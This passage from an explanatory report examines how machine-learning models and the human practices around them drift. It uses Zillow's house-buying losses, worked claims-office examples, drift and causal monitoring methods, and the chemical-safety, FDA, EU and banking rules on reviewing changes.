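| October 2021 | Zillow stops signing new contracts to buy houses | Company announcement |
| 2 November 2021 | Zillow announces that it will close the business | Company announcement |

*Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (Western District of Washington, 2022), in which a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the shareholders' complaint, restates the allegation about the February change. The same court's order letting the shareholders sue as a group, *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), restates the allegation about Project Ketchup. According to the shareholders, Zillow wanted to buy 5,000 houses a month and was falling behind its competitors. A judge deciding whether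 to dismiss a case generally assumes that the alleged facts are true, so neither ruling establishes that Zillow did these things.

If the allegations are correct, human involvement changed in two ways. First, Zillow removed an expert who could have looked at a particular house before the initial offer. Later it raised offers across the board because, according to the *Zillow amended complaint*, managers had decided that the model was pricing houses too low and causing the company to miss its purchase targets. An overlay that raises every offer by the same percentage can't correct the model's mistakes on individual houses. If the model overvalued a house beside a motorway, an analyst might notice, but the overlay would make Zillow pay even more for it.

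Like Uber's smaller crew, these would be management decisions rather than drift, because the shareholders describe Project Ketchup as a named project with a purpose.

### Two explanations for the same loss

Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow lost about $304 million on its house-buying business in the third quarter of 2021, after paying more for houses than it now expected to sell them for. The company planned to cut a quarter of its staff of more than 6,400.

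Zillow blamed the market for the closure. In the announcement (Zillow Group, 2021), chief executive Rich Barton said that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that the company had found prices too hard to forecast six months or more ahead and thought the business would need too much capital. House prices had been rising very fast, which is concept drift for a pricing model.

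The shareholders blame the overlays. Midpage's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc*, a case summary on a legal research site, puts the alleged overlays at 4 to 8 percentage points. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that Zillow was looking to sell 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each. At that price, the overlays would come to between $16,000 and $32,000 per house. As a rough comparison, the third-quarter loss was about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 houses bought that quarter.

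Overlays of that size could explain much of the loss, but the calculation doesn't prove that they caused it. The loss may include houses bought earlier, and Zillow may not have used overlays on every offer. If the model was pricing houses too low, part of each overlay only raised the offer to the house's true value.

The two explanations are compatible. For any house, ignoring fees and renovation costs,

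loss = (price paid − algorithm's price) + (algorithm's price − resale price).

The first bracket is what people added to the algorithm's price, and the second is the algorithm's forecasting error. Zillow could calculate both from its own records if it kept the algorithm's original prices. The public documents reviewed here give only totals and allegations, so outsiders can't divide the loss between the two.

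### Where the effects could multiply

On a single house, an overlay and a forecasting error add together, rather than multiplying like the two rates in the claims office. But higher offers also persuade more owners to sell, and the total loss is the average loss per house times the number of houses bought.

Suppose a company buys 1,000 houses a month for $400,000 each, and its model starts overvaluing them by 3%. It loses $12,000 per house, or $12 million a month. If instead the model is accurate but managers add 5% to every offer, the company loses $20,000 per house. The higher offers also attract twice as many sellers, so it buys 2,000 houses and loses $40 million. If both things happen, it loses $32,000 on each of 2,000 houses, or $64 million. That is $12 million more than the sum of the separate losses, because the model's error also affects the 1,000 extra houses.

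Buying houses faster than contractors could renovate them could also have made Zillow's forecasts less accurate, even if the model itself had stayed the same. In October, Zillow attributed its pause in buying to a backlog of renovations and "operational capacity constraints", according to National Mortgage Professional. The shareholders allege that the company had made the backlog worse by paying contractors less, so that some refused the work. A house that waits for renovation sells later, so the model has to forecast further ahead. If price changes are independent from month to month, the typical forecasting error grows with the square root of the time ahead. Doubling that time from three months to six would make the error about 40% larger.

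Both interactions are plausible, and Zillow's own figures fit them to some extent, since it bought more than three times as many houses as it sold in its last full quarter of buying. But those figures don't show how many purchases resulted from overlays, or how much longer houses waited because of the backlog. Public evidence indicates that the market was difficult and that Zillow bought houses very rapidly. The overlays remain an allegation, and nobody has measured whether they made the forecasting errors more costly.

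## What machine-learning monitoring does not see

Uber's test cars recorded what their software did, and Zillow knew what it had paid for each house. MLOps monitoring routinely uses records like these. Engineers compare current figures with expected ones, and software sends an alert when the two differ too much. Most of these figures describe the model, so they can stay normal while the people around it change how they work.

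Suppose the invented claims office runs six common monitors, and clerks start checking less carefully while everything else stays the same. The model still makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions, but the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, so 200 wrong letters go out each month instead of 100. Four of the monitors show no change, and the other two seem to improve. Staff correct 300 decisions instead of 400, and because the office treats its final decisions as the correct answers, the model's measured error rate falls from 4% to 3%.

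| Monitor | What engineers compare | What it can detect | A practice change that it misses or misreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service health | Response times and failed requests with set limits | Outages and overload | Clerks approve claims unread |
| Input distribution | Recent inputs with those of a reference period | Data drift | Clerks check less carefully after the model has answered |
| Output distribution | Recent answers or scores with earlier ones | Many provider changes, and data drift that alters the answers | Another department starts using the answers for a new purpose |
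| Accuracy on delayed labels | Past predictions with what later happened | Concept drift | Staff act on the predictions and change the outcomes |
| Estimated accuracy without labels | The accuracy expected on current inputs with the accuracy in testing | A shift toward harder cases | Staff record an input differently |
| Correction rate | The share of outputs that staff change with the share in earlier months | Sudden changes in the model's errors or in checking | Staff catch a smaller share of a larger number of errors |

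Service monitors work well for outages, which cause failed requests and long waits. But these monitors count a wrong answer as a success if it arrives quickly. Similarly, if clerks approve claims without reading them, the queue gets shorter, and a manager who watches only waiting times will see an improvement.

### The stability index and its reference period

A common measure of change in a model's inputs is the *population stability index*. Engineers sort an input into categories. Let pᵢ be the share of recent cases in category i, and qᵢ the share in the reference period. Then

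index = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The index is 0 if no share has changed. Otherwise it is positive, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. By custom, a value above 0.25 counts as a large shift and sets off an alarm.

Suppose half of the claims in January include a photograph of the damage. The staff who register claims gradually stop asking for one, and the share of claims without a photograph rises by 5 percentage points a month until it reaches 75% in June. Comparing June with January gives

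(0.75 − 0.50) × ln(0.75/0.50) + (0.25 − 0.50) × ln(0.25/0.50) ≈ 0.27.

| Month | Claims without a photograph | Index against the previous month | Index against January |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 55% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| March | 60% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| April | 65% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| May | 70% | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| June | 75% | 0.01 | 0.27 |

The monthly values add up to only about 0.055 because both factors in the formula grow with the size of the shift. A shift one-fifth as large gives an index about one twenty-fifth as large. An office that always compares a month with the one before (a *rolling* reference window) therefore gets no alarm, while an office that keeps comparing with January (a *fixed* window) gets one in June.

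A fixed window suits slow drift, and the natural reference is the period in which somebody judged the arrangement safe. But it also reacts to changes that nobody needs to fix. An index that uses January as its reference may set off an alarm every summer, and after a harmless permanent change the alarm continues until someone resets the reference. A rolling window adapts to such changes by itself and still detects sudden ones. An office can run both, and for seasonal inputs it can add a comparison with the same month a year earlier.

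Resetting the reference needs care, because frequent resets turn a fixed window into a slow rolling one. If the office in the example resets the reference in April, when the index is 0.09, the index in June is only 0.05. Each reset may look reasonable, as each decision to accept O-ring damage did at NASA.

A lower alarm level would help a rolling window but would also produce more alarms. With 10,000 claims a month, chance alone produces an index of about 0.0002, so the monthly value of 0.01 is clearly a real change. An alarm at 0.005 would detect every step, but it would also go off whenever the share moved by about 3.5 percentage points. A model may have dozens of inputs, each of which could set off such alarms. Leest and colleagues warn that an alert for every shift in the inputs produces many false alarms, and they quote an engineer for whom "the pain point is dealing with that alert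 fatigue".

Engineers usually calculate the index for one input at a time, so it can also miss a change in how inputs combine. Suppose half of all claims are large, half lack a photograph, and the two are unrelated. If half the claims are still large later, but every large claim lacks a photograph and every small claim has one, both indexes are still 0, although the model now receives a very different set of claims.

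When an alarm goes off, somebody has to find the cause. The index is the same whether customers have stopped sending photographs or staff have stopped asking for them, but the remedies differ. Leest and colleagues propose that experts write down possible causes in advance, describing how each would change the inputs and how sure they are. For instance, an expert who is very confident that a marketing campaign would bring the average customer's age to 18 could enter a normal distribution with mean 18 and standard deviation 1. When the inputs drift, software calculates a *Bayes factor* for each scenario, which measures how much better that scenario explains the recent data than the training data do.

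The claims office could include scenarios about its own staff, such as registration clerks no longer asking for photographs. But somebody has to think of each scenario first. Leest and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated events, which it identified more accurately when the experts' estimates were closer to the truth.

### Outputs, estimated accuracy and corrections

A simple way to monitor a model's outputs is to set a limit on how often it gives a certain answer. For the customer-service chatbot that Ackerman and colleagues describe, that would be a limit on the share of calls passed to human agents. But if the agents start closing those calls with a standard reply, the share stays the same even though customers get worse service.

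A model can also keep giving each answer at the same rate while its answers get worse. In the claims office, 200 of the model's 1,000 monthly refusals are wrong. If that number rises to 300 while the total stays at 1,000, a monitor that counts refusals shows no change. Log-probability tracking can detect finer changes in a rented model, but it also misses anything that happens after the model answers.

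Accuracy is harder to monitor because the correct answers often arrive late. In the web shop that Leest and colleagues describe, a month or a year may pass before anyone knows whether a customer has left. In the meantime, engineers can estimate accuracy by combining the error rates they measured in testing with the current mix of inputs. When storms raised the invented office's complicated claims from 2,000 to 4,000 a month, this method would have correctly estimated 750 errors before anyone had checked any claims.

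The estimate depends on the old error rates still being right for each kind of input. The staff who open the mail mark odd-looking claims "query". At first they marked 1,000 claims, of which 600 were not covered, and 500 of the 9,000 unmarked claims were not covered. A very simple model that refuses every marked claim and approves the rest would wrongly refuse 400 claims and wrongly approve 500, making 900 errors.

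Then staff start marking only half as many claims of each kind. The model now wrongly refuses 200 claims and wrongly approves 800, or 1,000 errors in total. Applying the old error rates to the 500 marked claims (40%) and the 9,500 unmarked ones (5.6%) gives an estimate of about 730 errors, so the estimated accuracy has risen even though the real accuracy has fallen.

Some methods instead use the model's average confidence in its answers as the estimate. This estimate becomes unreliable when the model's calibration decays, as it did in several of the hospital models.

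The correction rate is the only one of the six that records what staff do, but it combines the model's error rate with the share of errors that staff catch. The office's usual 4% could also mean that the model gets 8% wrong and staff catch half of the errors, in which case 400 wrong letters go out each month instead of 100. When engineers repair only the errors that staff find, the rate can return to its old level after checking has weakened.

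### Labels when staff act on predictions

Waiting for real outcomes doesn't fully solve the problem, because staff may have changed them by acting on the model's predictions. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) treats monitoring as a question about cause and effect. Its example is a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. A clinician who sees the prediction can either schedule a follow-up appointment after five days or discharge the patient without one.

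One can judge the model by its *positive predictive value*, the share of patients flagged as high-risk who return, and its *negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged patients who don't. If clinicians mostly give appointments to high-risk patients, the observed positive predictive value is too low and the observed negative predictive value is too high.

To define the quantity they want, Feng and colleagues use *potential outcomes*. Let Y(0) be 1 if a patient would return without a follow-up appointment, and let Y(1) be 1 if the same patient would return despite having one. A hospital can observe only one of the two for each patient. The positive predictive value without follow-up is

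P(Y(0) = 1 | flagged),

the share of *all* flagged patients who would return if none of them had an appointment. A similar quantity describes what would happen if all of them had one.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 50 frail and 50 sturdier. Without follow-up, 80% of the frail patients and 40% of the sturdier ones would return, so the true return rate without follow-up is 60%. Clinicians give appointments to 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the sturdier ones, which leaves 10 frail and 40 sturdier patients without an appointment. Of these, 8 frail and 16 sturdier patients return, so the observed return rate among patients without an appointment is 24 out of 50, or 48%.

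*Inverse propensity weighting* corrects this by letting each patient without an appointment also represent similar patients who had one. Frail patients had a 20% chance of going without, so each one who did counts as 1/0.2 = 5 patients. Sturdier patients had an 80% chance, so each one who did counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25. With these weights, the 8 frail and 16 sturdier patients who returned count as 8 × 5 + 16 × 1.25 = 60 returns out of 100, the true value.

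But the weights depend on how clinicians behave, so practice drift makes them wrong. Suppose clinicians start giving appointments to 90% of the frail patients, while the model and patients stay the same. Now only 5 frail patients go without an appointment, and 4 return. With the old weights, the estimate drops from 60% to 40%, which raises a false alarm about the model.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose clinicians give appointments to only 70% of the frail patients, so 15 go without, while the frail patients' real risk without follow-up falls from 80% to 53%. The model still flags all of them. Again 8 return, and the old weights again give 60%, but the true value has dropped to about 47%. The monitor shows neither the change in the model's performance nor the change in clinicians' practice.

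Feng and colleagues therefore add a second monitor that looks for changes in how clinicians choose treatments. Before monitoring starts, the hospital also needs a period in which it only learns the treatment pattern. Their method relies on two assumptions:

- *Positivity*: every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment.
- *Conditional exchangeability*: among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared.

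A hospital can't verify exchangeability from its own records, because a clinician may give an appointment to someone who looks unwell in a way that nobody writes down. Positivity is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because clinicians may then treat nearly everyone it flags. A hospital can satisfy both assumptions by assigning follow-up appointments at random with known probabilities, if that is ethical.

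### How well the causal monitors work

To decide when to raise an alarm, Feng and colleagues use a *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart. In simplified form, with a minimum acceptable predictive value c, the chart tracks

C(t) = max over starting points τ of Σ (c − rᵢ), summed over flagged patients from τ to t,

where rᵢ is the patient's weighted result. If c is 55% and the true value falls to 47%, each flagged patient adds 0.08 on average, so the sum grows by about 40 after 500 patients. Taking the maximum over starting points is necessary because nobody knows when the decline began. The hospital sets an alarm limit high enough to keep false alarms rare.

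The study compared three standards for the model. One requires the average predictive values to stay above a minimum, and another requires this within each of several patient groups. The strictest requires that predicted risks not be overconfident for any group. Each standard can be checked with either ordinary hospital data or data from randomized treatment, which makes six monitoring procedures.

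In simulations, patients' risk rose suddenly after the first 500 patients. The researchers tested twelve settings, varying which treatment the change affected, which patients it affected, and how large it was. A seventh, naïve procedure ignored the effect of treatment. It detected the change fastest when the change affected everyone, partly because treating flagged patients had already lowered the observed positive value when the hospital introduced the model. In some other settings, it was among the slowest.

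Of the procedures that accounted for treatment, those that looked for overconfident predictions were consistently the most likely to detect the change. Randomization sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up appointments, but slowed it when the change affected patients without them, because randomization left fewer such patients to observe.

Feng and colleagues conclude that using ordinary data to check for overconfidence is a reasonable choice in this case. This check compares each predicted risk with what happened under the treatment the patient actually received, so it needs no weights. Clinicians can therefore change how often they treat patients without biasing the check, as long as exchangeability holds. An alarm is harder to interpret, though, because the model may have been miscalibrated from the start.

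These simulation results cover only one way in which staff can affect the data. Feng and colleagues list others that can also change over time. Clinicians may start using the model only for difficult patients, or too early in a hospital stay. Insurers may pay for different care depending on the predicted risk. Emergency doctors may be quicker to readmit someone whom the model once called high-risk, which makes the prediction partly self-fulfilling.

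An earlier paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), looks more closely at clinicians' trust. It examines a simpler approach that uses only patients who received standard care, whose outcomes no extra treatment has altered. This approach can work if exchangeability holds. It can also work if clinicians use unrecorded information, provided the resulting bias stays constant, because a constant bias cancels out when engineers look only for changes.

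The simulated clinicians fell into three groups: those who ignored the model, those who treated patients in proportion to predicted risk, and those who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When risk changed most among the highest-risk patients, the third group's excessive trust substantially delayed the alarm, because most of the patients whose risk had changed received extra treatment and dropped out of the monitored data. When risk changed equally at both ends of the scale, trust made little difference.

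In another simulation, which comes close to the problem of two simultaneous drifts, the model's performance declined and clinicians began to give more weight to a risk factor that was not in the records. When both changes happened at once, the monitor's power to detect the decline fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this worst case unlikely, because clinicians would have to know exactly when the model had begun to fail. They also designed the change in treatment to hide the decline, so the 30% is not an estimate of the usual loss. Still, the simulation shows that a reasonable reaction by clinicians can make a monitor less sensitive just when the model gets worse.

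### Failures without an alert

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) studies failures during which every measurement looks normal. Bajaj calls such a failure *incidental* if an available signal could have revealed it but nobody monitored it, and *structural* if no available signal could have. If the claims office keeps only its final decisions, a fall in the catch rate is a structural failure. Seeding errors in the clerks' queue would create the missing signal.

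The paper's main statistic is that 53% of public incidents were "silent", meaning that no alert went off and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The evidence for it is weaker than the abstract suggests:

- The abstract refers to 50 real-world incidents, but 14 of them are synthetic composites. The 53% is 19 of the 36 public ones.
- Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second person labelled 20 incidents and agreed on all of them, but only about the type of failure. That person also wrote one of the studies that Bajaj cites.
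- The paper names some of its court cases, regulatory filings and company reports, but leaves the source of each incident to an online repository.
- Bajaj describes the incidents as failures of large language models, yet they include the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999.

Bajaj's paper is also internally inconsistent. The abstract describes operational failures as always silent, but the body describes them as delayed and evaluation failures as the silent ones. In a worked example of a "failure budget", Bajaj reports that a credit service has used 50% of its allowance, but the paper's formula gives 5%. All the operational examples are synthetic.

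Even with perfect labels, 53% would not be the share of all failures that escape monitoring, because failures that an alert stops early rarely reach a court or a regulator. The difference between types of failure is more believable. None of the four public infrastructure incidents was silent, and the median time to detect them was two hours. All five evaluation failures were silent, with a median detection time of 720 hours, but the paper defines that type as a failure of the measurements, so this result follows partly from the definition.

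Bajaj also describes a New York lawyer who filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer's own review failed to catch them. Bajaj recommends monitoring output lengths, error rates, citation checks and alert coverage, among other things, but not how reliably people review the output.

One monitor is seldom enough even to monitor the model. In a study by Pandey that Bajaj cites, a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5, a change that an office watching only accuracy would have missed.

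### Who does the monitoring

To establish what monitoring should include, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on these workshops and a review of 87 papers, and sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

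Most of the monitors in the claims office track functionality and operations. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift and capturing feedback loops between people and AI as separate challenges. They say best practices, tested methods and even shared terminology are still at an early stage, and report repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. Their work is particularly relevant to systems that generate text or images, though they consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning too.

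In *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software*, Mailach and Siegmund analysed 73 recorded talks and discussions (66 hours) from an online community of machine-learning practitioners, rather than conducting their own interviews. Most speakers held leading positions. The researchers found 17 *anti-patterns*, recurring bad outcomes that they trace mainly to missing leadership, poor communication and teams that work in isolation.

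A team that supplies data may change the definition of a value without telling the team whose model uses it, perhaps because it doesn't know the model exists. The predictions then go wrong, and the cause is hard to find. An input monitor may detect the change if the values shift noticeably, but the people who can explain it work in another department.

In another case, a model performed badly as soon as it went live, and its developer later discovered by chance that the training data had come from only one of several data streams. A stability index that used the training data as a fixed reference might have revealed the mismatch on the first day. A rolling window would have missed it, because it would have compared each day of live data only with the day before.

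The study is good evidence that these problems occur in many kinds of company, but it doesn't show how common they are. Mailach and Siegmund chose not to count them. They selected their first videos by searching the transcripts for the word "team", so organizational problems were likely to feature prominently. Most of the anti-patterns concern getting a model into use, and the talks date from 2020 to 2022.

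Monitoring is subject to practice drift because it depends heavily on the engineers on call. In two interview studies that Leest and colleagues cite, automatic detection of concept drift was not one of the main tools. The engineers who know which alerts matter may leave, and documentation is often too thin for their successors to learn from. An office can therefore keep every monitor running while its response to alerts gets worse. Neither these interviews nor the talks show what share of organizations monitor their models.

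### What good monitoring can catch

Engineers can reasonably reply that these are arguments for better monitoring, and that good monitoring already catches many failures. Outages are the clearest example, but a test by Feng and colleagues suggests that a well-chosen monitor can also detect changes in the relation between predictions and outcomes.

Researchers trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records from January 2018 to May 2019 at the University of California, San Francisco. They left the model unchanged and replayed records from mid-December 2019 onward through a CUSUM monitor, as if the hospital had been using it. The monitor covered patients who had received fewer than two anti-nausea drugs. It raised an alarm in late 2020, several months after the chart had begun to climb in May.

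The researchers had accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, so the alarm alone is only moderate evidence of a real change. But they had good reasons to expect a real change. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and infection may have affected the health of many of them. The anesthesia department had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs.

A second version of the model, which the researchers retrained after every ten patients, set off no alarm. It stayed well calibrated, but its AUROC was only 0.63, up from 0.59 at the start of the pandemic. Because the monitor tested only calibration, a hospital that took the absence of an alarm as proof that the model was useful would have relied on one that ranked patients only a little better than chance.

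The alarm about the unchanged model would still have given the hospital a reason to investigate, but it could not separate the effects of the new drug routine from those of the new mix of patients. To do that, investigators would need to know when the anesthesia department changed its routine and which patients were affected. Those facts are more likely to be in the department's records than in the model's.

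## What safety management does not see

Safety management works best with changes that somebody has decided to make, as is usually the case when an anesthesia department changes how it gives anti-nausea drugs. A manager proposes a change, and it is reviewed before anyone carries it out. Auditors compare the work with the written procedure. Staff report incidents, and investigators look for the causes. Some organizations also keep a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It lists the argument's assumptions, for example that clerks read every claim before a letter goes out.

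All of this depends on somebody noticing something to review, audit or report. But a provider can change a model without anyone in the buyer's organization proposing it, and clerks can start to read less carefully without anyone deciding they should.

### Which changes need a review

The chemical industry has unusually detailed rules on management of change. In the United States, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, such as 1,500 pounds or more of chlorine. It doesn't apply to an insurer's software, but its wording is precise enough to test how it would apply to a machine-learning model.

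Employers must have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect the process. Before a change, they must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions it requires, how long it will take, and who must authorize it. They must also train the affected workers before starting up the changed process.

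Model drift resembles some of the changes that the rule covers. An appendix of nonmandatory guidance counts "computer program revisions" as changes to equipment. It also lists new raw materials and new production rates as sources of change in technology, and both are similar to data drift. But a plant knows when it orders a different raw material, while the hypothetical claims office gets no notice that storms are about to double its complicated claims.

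The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the rule, explains in *Management of Organizational Change* (2009) that changes in staffing can also require a review. If a plant reduces the crew that runs a process, the remaining operators may be unable to follow the existing procedures. OSHA also mentions changes in staff experience, and budget cuts that lead to less frequent equipment tests. By analogy, Uber would have needed a review before removing the second person from its test cars, and the claims office would need one when its longest-serving clerks retire. But all of OSHA's examples are changes that a manager would know about, unlike a gradual change that no manager planned, such as clerks reading a little faster every month.

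### Would an updated model be a "replacement in kind"?

Employers don't need a review for a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". A plant can therefore swap a worn valve for one with the same material, size and pressure rating. Without this exemption, routine maintenance would require constant reviews.

For a model, the answer depends on its specification, not its name. Updates A and B from the earlier example both raise the claims model's accuracy from 95% to 96%, but each month update A lets through 27 more wrong letters and update B lets through 7 fewer.

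| Specification | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of all decisions correct | Meets it, so no review | Meets it, so no review |
| At most 15% errors on complicated claims and 2.5% on simple ones | Fails, with 3.75% errors on simple claims | Meets it, so no review |

Under the loose specification, the harmful update counts as a replacement in kind. The detailed specification distinguishes the two updates, but only because it happens to divide claims the way the clerks do. A few measurements describe a valve fairly completely, but a language model that writes letters could change in ways nobody thought to specify. A buyer should therefore treat an updated model as a change unless tests against a detailed specification show otherwise. OSHA's rule governs chemical plants, so it applies here only by analogy.

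Reviewing a change *before* it happens, as the rule requires, is also difficult with models. A provider can alter a model that is already in use, whereas a valve's manufacturer doesn't alter valves already in the pipe. With version drift, the buyer may find out about the change afterwards or never.

### Steps too small to declare

Suppose the claims office reviews any change it expects to lower the catch rate by 5 percentage points or more. Over two years, it makes ten smaller changes, such as a shorter training course, a busier shift and a simpler checklist. Each lowers the catch rate by 2 points and lets through 10 more wrong letters a month. None needs a review, but together they lower the catch rate from 80% to 60% and raise the number of wrong letters that get through from 100 to 200 a month.

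This procedure compares each step only with the one before, as a stability index with a rolling window does. The office would have to compare its current catch rate with the one in its safety case to notice the total change.

The appendix to the Code of Federal Regulations suggests two partial remedies. It warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent, so employers should set a time limit for each one. An expiry date would have ended the claims office's one-month exemption for claims under 200 euros. The appendix also lets operators vary their work within set limits, such as a temperature range, and calls for a review of anything outside them. The claims office could set a minimum catch rate of 75% on seeded errors. A lower rate would trigger a review even if nobody had proposed a change.

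### Audits, incident reports and assumptions

Employers under the chemical rule must audit their compliance at least every three years to verify that their procedures are adequate and that people follow them. The appendix recommends interviews and observation as well as reviewing paperwork. Such an audit could find clerks who skip attachments, but it would be less likely to find those who open every attachment and barely read it, because they will probably read more carefully while an auditor is watching.

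A slow decline can also become large in the three years between audits. If the claims office's catch rate falls by half a percentage point a month, it drops from 80% to 62% by the next audit. By then, the office has sent about 1,700 more wrong letters than it would have at 80%.

Employers must also keep written procedures in line with current practice and certify each year that they are accurate. If practice has become less careful, the easiest way to make the two agree is to rewrite the manual. The next audit will then find nothing wrong. Vaughan found a similar pattern at NASA, where every step had formal approval. The rule offers some protection because a change to procedures needs its own review, but the reviewers have to check whether the new practice is safe, not only whether the manual describes it correctly.

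Incident reporting works best for events that stand out. Under the chemical rule, an investigation must start within 48 hours of any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have caused one, which includes near misses. In the claims office, no single wrong letter looks like an accident, and the closest equivalent to a near miss is an error that a clerk catches. When clerks check less carefully, they catch fewer errors, so a safety officer who counts near misses would see an apparent improvement.

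A safety case can state the right assumptions and still go out of date. The claims office's safety case might assume that the model gets 5% of decisions wrong, that clerks catch 80% of the errors, and that nobody uses the answers for anything except letters. The provider, the clerks and the fraud department can each make one of these assumptions false without looking at the safety case. Chemical plants have a comparable document, the process hazard analysis, which a team must update at least every five years. If a model were replaced as often as the one behind DeepSeek's alias, it could go through more than 30 versions in that time.

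### Asynchronous evolution

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson uses the term *asynchronous evolution* for a change in one part of a system without the necessary changes in other parts. The term also covers cases where one part of a well-designed system deteriorates. The Ariane 5 rocket used the same inertial reference software as Ariane 4 but flew a different trajectory, and it was lost on its first flight in 1996. The conditions around the software had changed, as they do in data drift. In 1998, controllers lost contact with the SOHO solar observatory, partly because nobody had told them that a software procedure for its gyroscopes now worked differently. In that case the software itself had changed, as it does when a provider updates a model.

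Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Anyone who controls a process needs a goal, a way to act, an accurate picture of the process, and feedback to keep that picture current. People who supervise automation also need an accurate picture of the automation. At Three Mile Island, the operators' picture was wrong because an indicator showed the command sent to a valve, not the valve's position. Similarly, a log entry can show that a clerk opened a file but not whether the clerk read it.

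In the claims office, update A leaves clerks with a wrong idea of where the model makes mistakes, and practice drift leaves engineers with a wrong idea of how carefully clerks check. Both groups may still be doing their own jobs well. Traditional safety tools are poorly suited to such cases because, as *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) explains, they assume that accidents come from component failures, including human errors.

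Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts with a diagram of who controls what, and through which instructions and feedback. Analysts then search the diagram for paths to harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies STAMP to AI, argues that extra controls help when people derive them from such a diagram and check them against it. Controls added without one tend to drift away from how the system really works. The paper concedes that any diagram is only a partial picture. It can also go out of date, as a safety case can, unless someone redraws it when the work changes. Leveson's examples are good evidence that asynchronous evolution contributes to accidents, but they don't show how often it happens around machine-learning models.

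### What current rules require

AI rules differ in what triggers a review and who must do it. Most deal mainly with the model or its purpose, and less with how carefully people check the model.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device submit a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though significant changes outside the plan may still need one. The plan covers changes to the device, so it doesn't apply when a ward stops double-checking the device's output.

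The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists user behavior, workflow and clinical guidelines as possible influences on how a device performs in practice. It asks what effect usage patterns have over time and what should trigger a closer evaluation, with answers due by 1 December 2025. But the request doesn't propose any policy, so it creates no duty to review anything.

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, when a high-risk system undergoes a *substantial modification*. This is a change after the system reaches the market that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Providers must also run *post-market monitoring*, collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life.

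The Act also gives duties to *deployers*, the organizations that use a system. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system's operation, and tell the provider about risks they find. An organization that gives a system a new high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties. If staff check less carefully, the deployer may be failing in its oversight duty, but that alone doesn't require a new conformity assessment. These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

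The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April, replaces guidance from 2011 and is mainly for American banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, announces the same change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

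The Federal Reserve's guidance comes close to addressing practice drift when it warns that a sound, accurate model can still be risky if people misuse it. It also suggests further analysis and a review of existing controls when a bank extends a model to a new use. For monitoring, it lists changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, data and markets, but not less careful checking by staff. It tells banks to consider how models interact with each other, but gives no similar advice on how a model's errors interact with human checking.

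The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a conventional fraud score but not a rented language model that reads claims. As of April, the regulators were planning a request for information that would include generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

Other rules require checks at fixed intervals. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI tools they use in hiring. The result counts as evidence for up to a year, but a provider could replace the model the day after the audit. Facchini therefore argues that changes to the model should trigger new audits, and that providers should have to announce those changes.

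| Rule | What starts a review | Who must act | Does a change in user practice start one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical-safety rule | A change to the process or its procedures, except a replacement in kind | Employer | Yes, if it changes procedures and somebody declares it |
| FDA change control plan | A significant device change outside the plan | Manufacturer | Not by itself |
| EU AI Act | A substantial modification | Provider, sometimes the deployer | A new purpose can; weaker checking alone does not |
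| US bank guidance | The bank's own judgment, for example about a new use | Bank, without a binding duty | A new use can; weaker checking is not mentioned |
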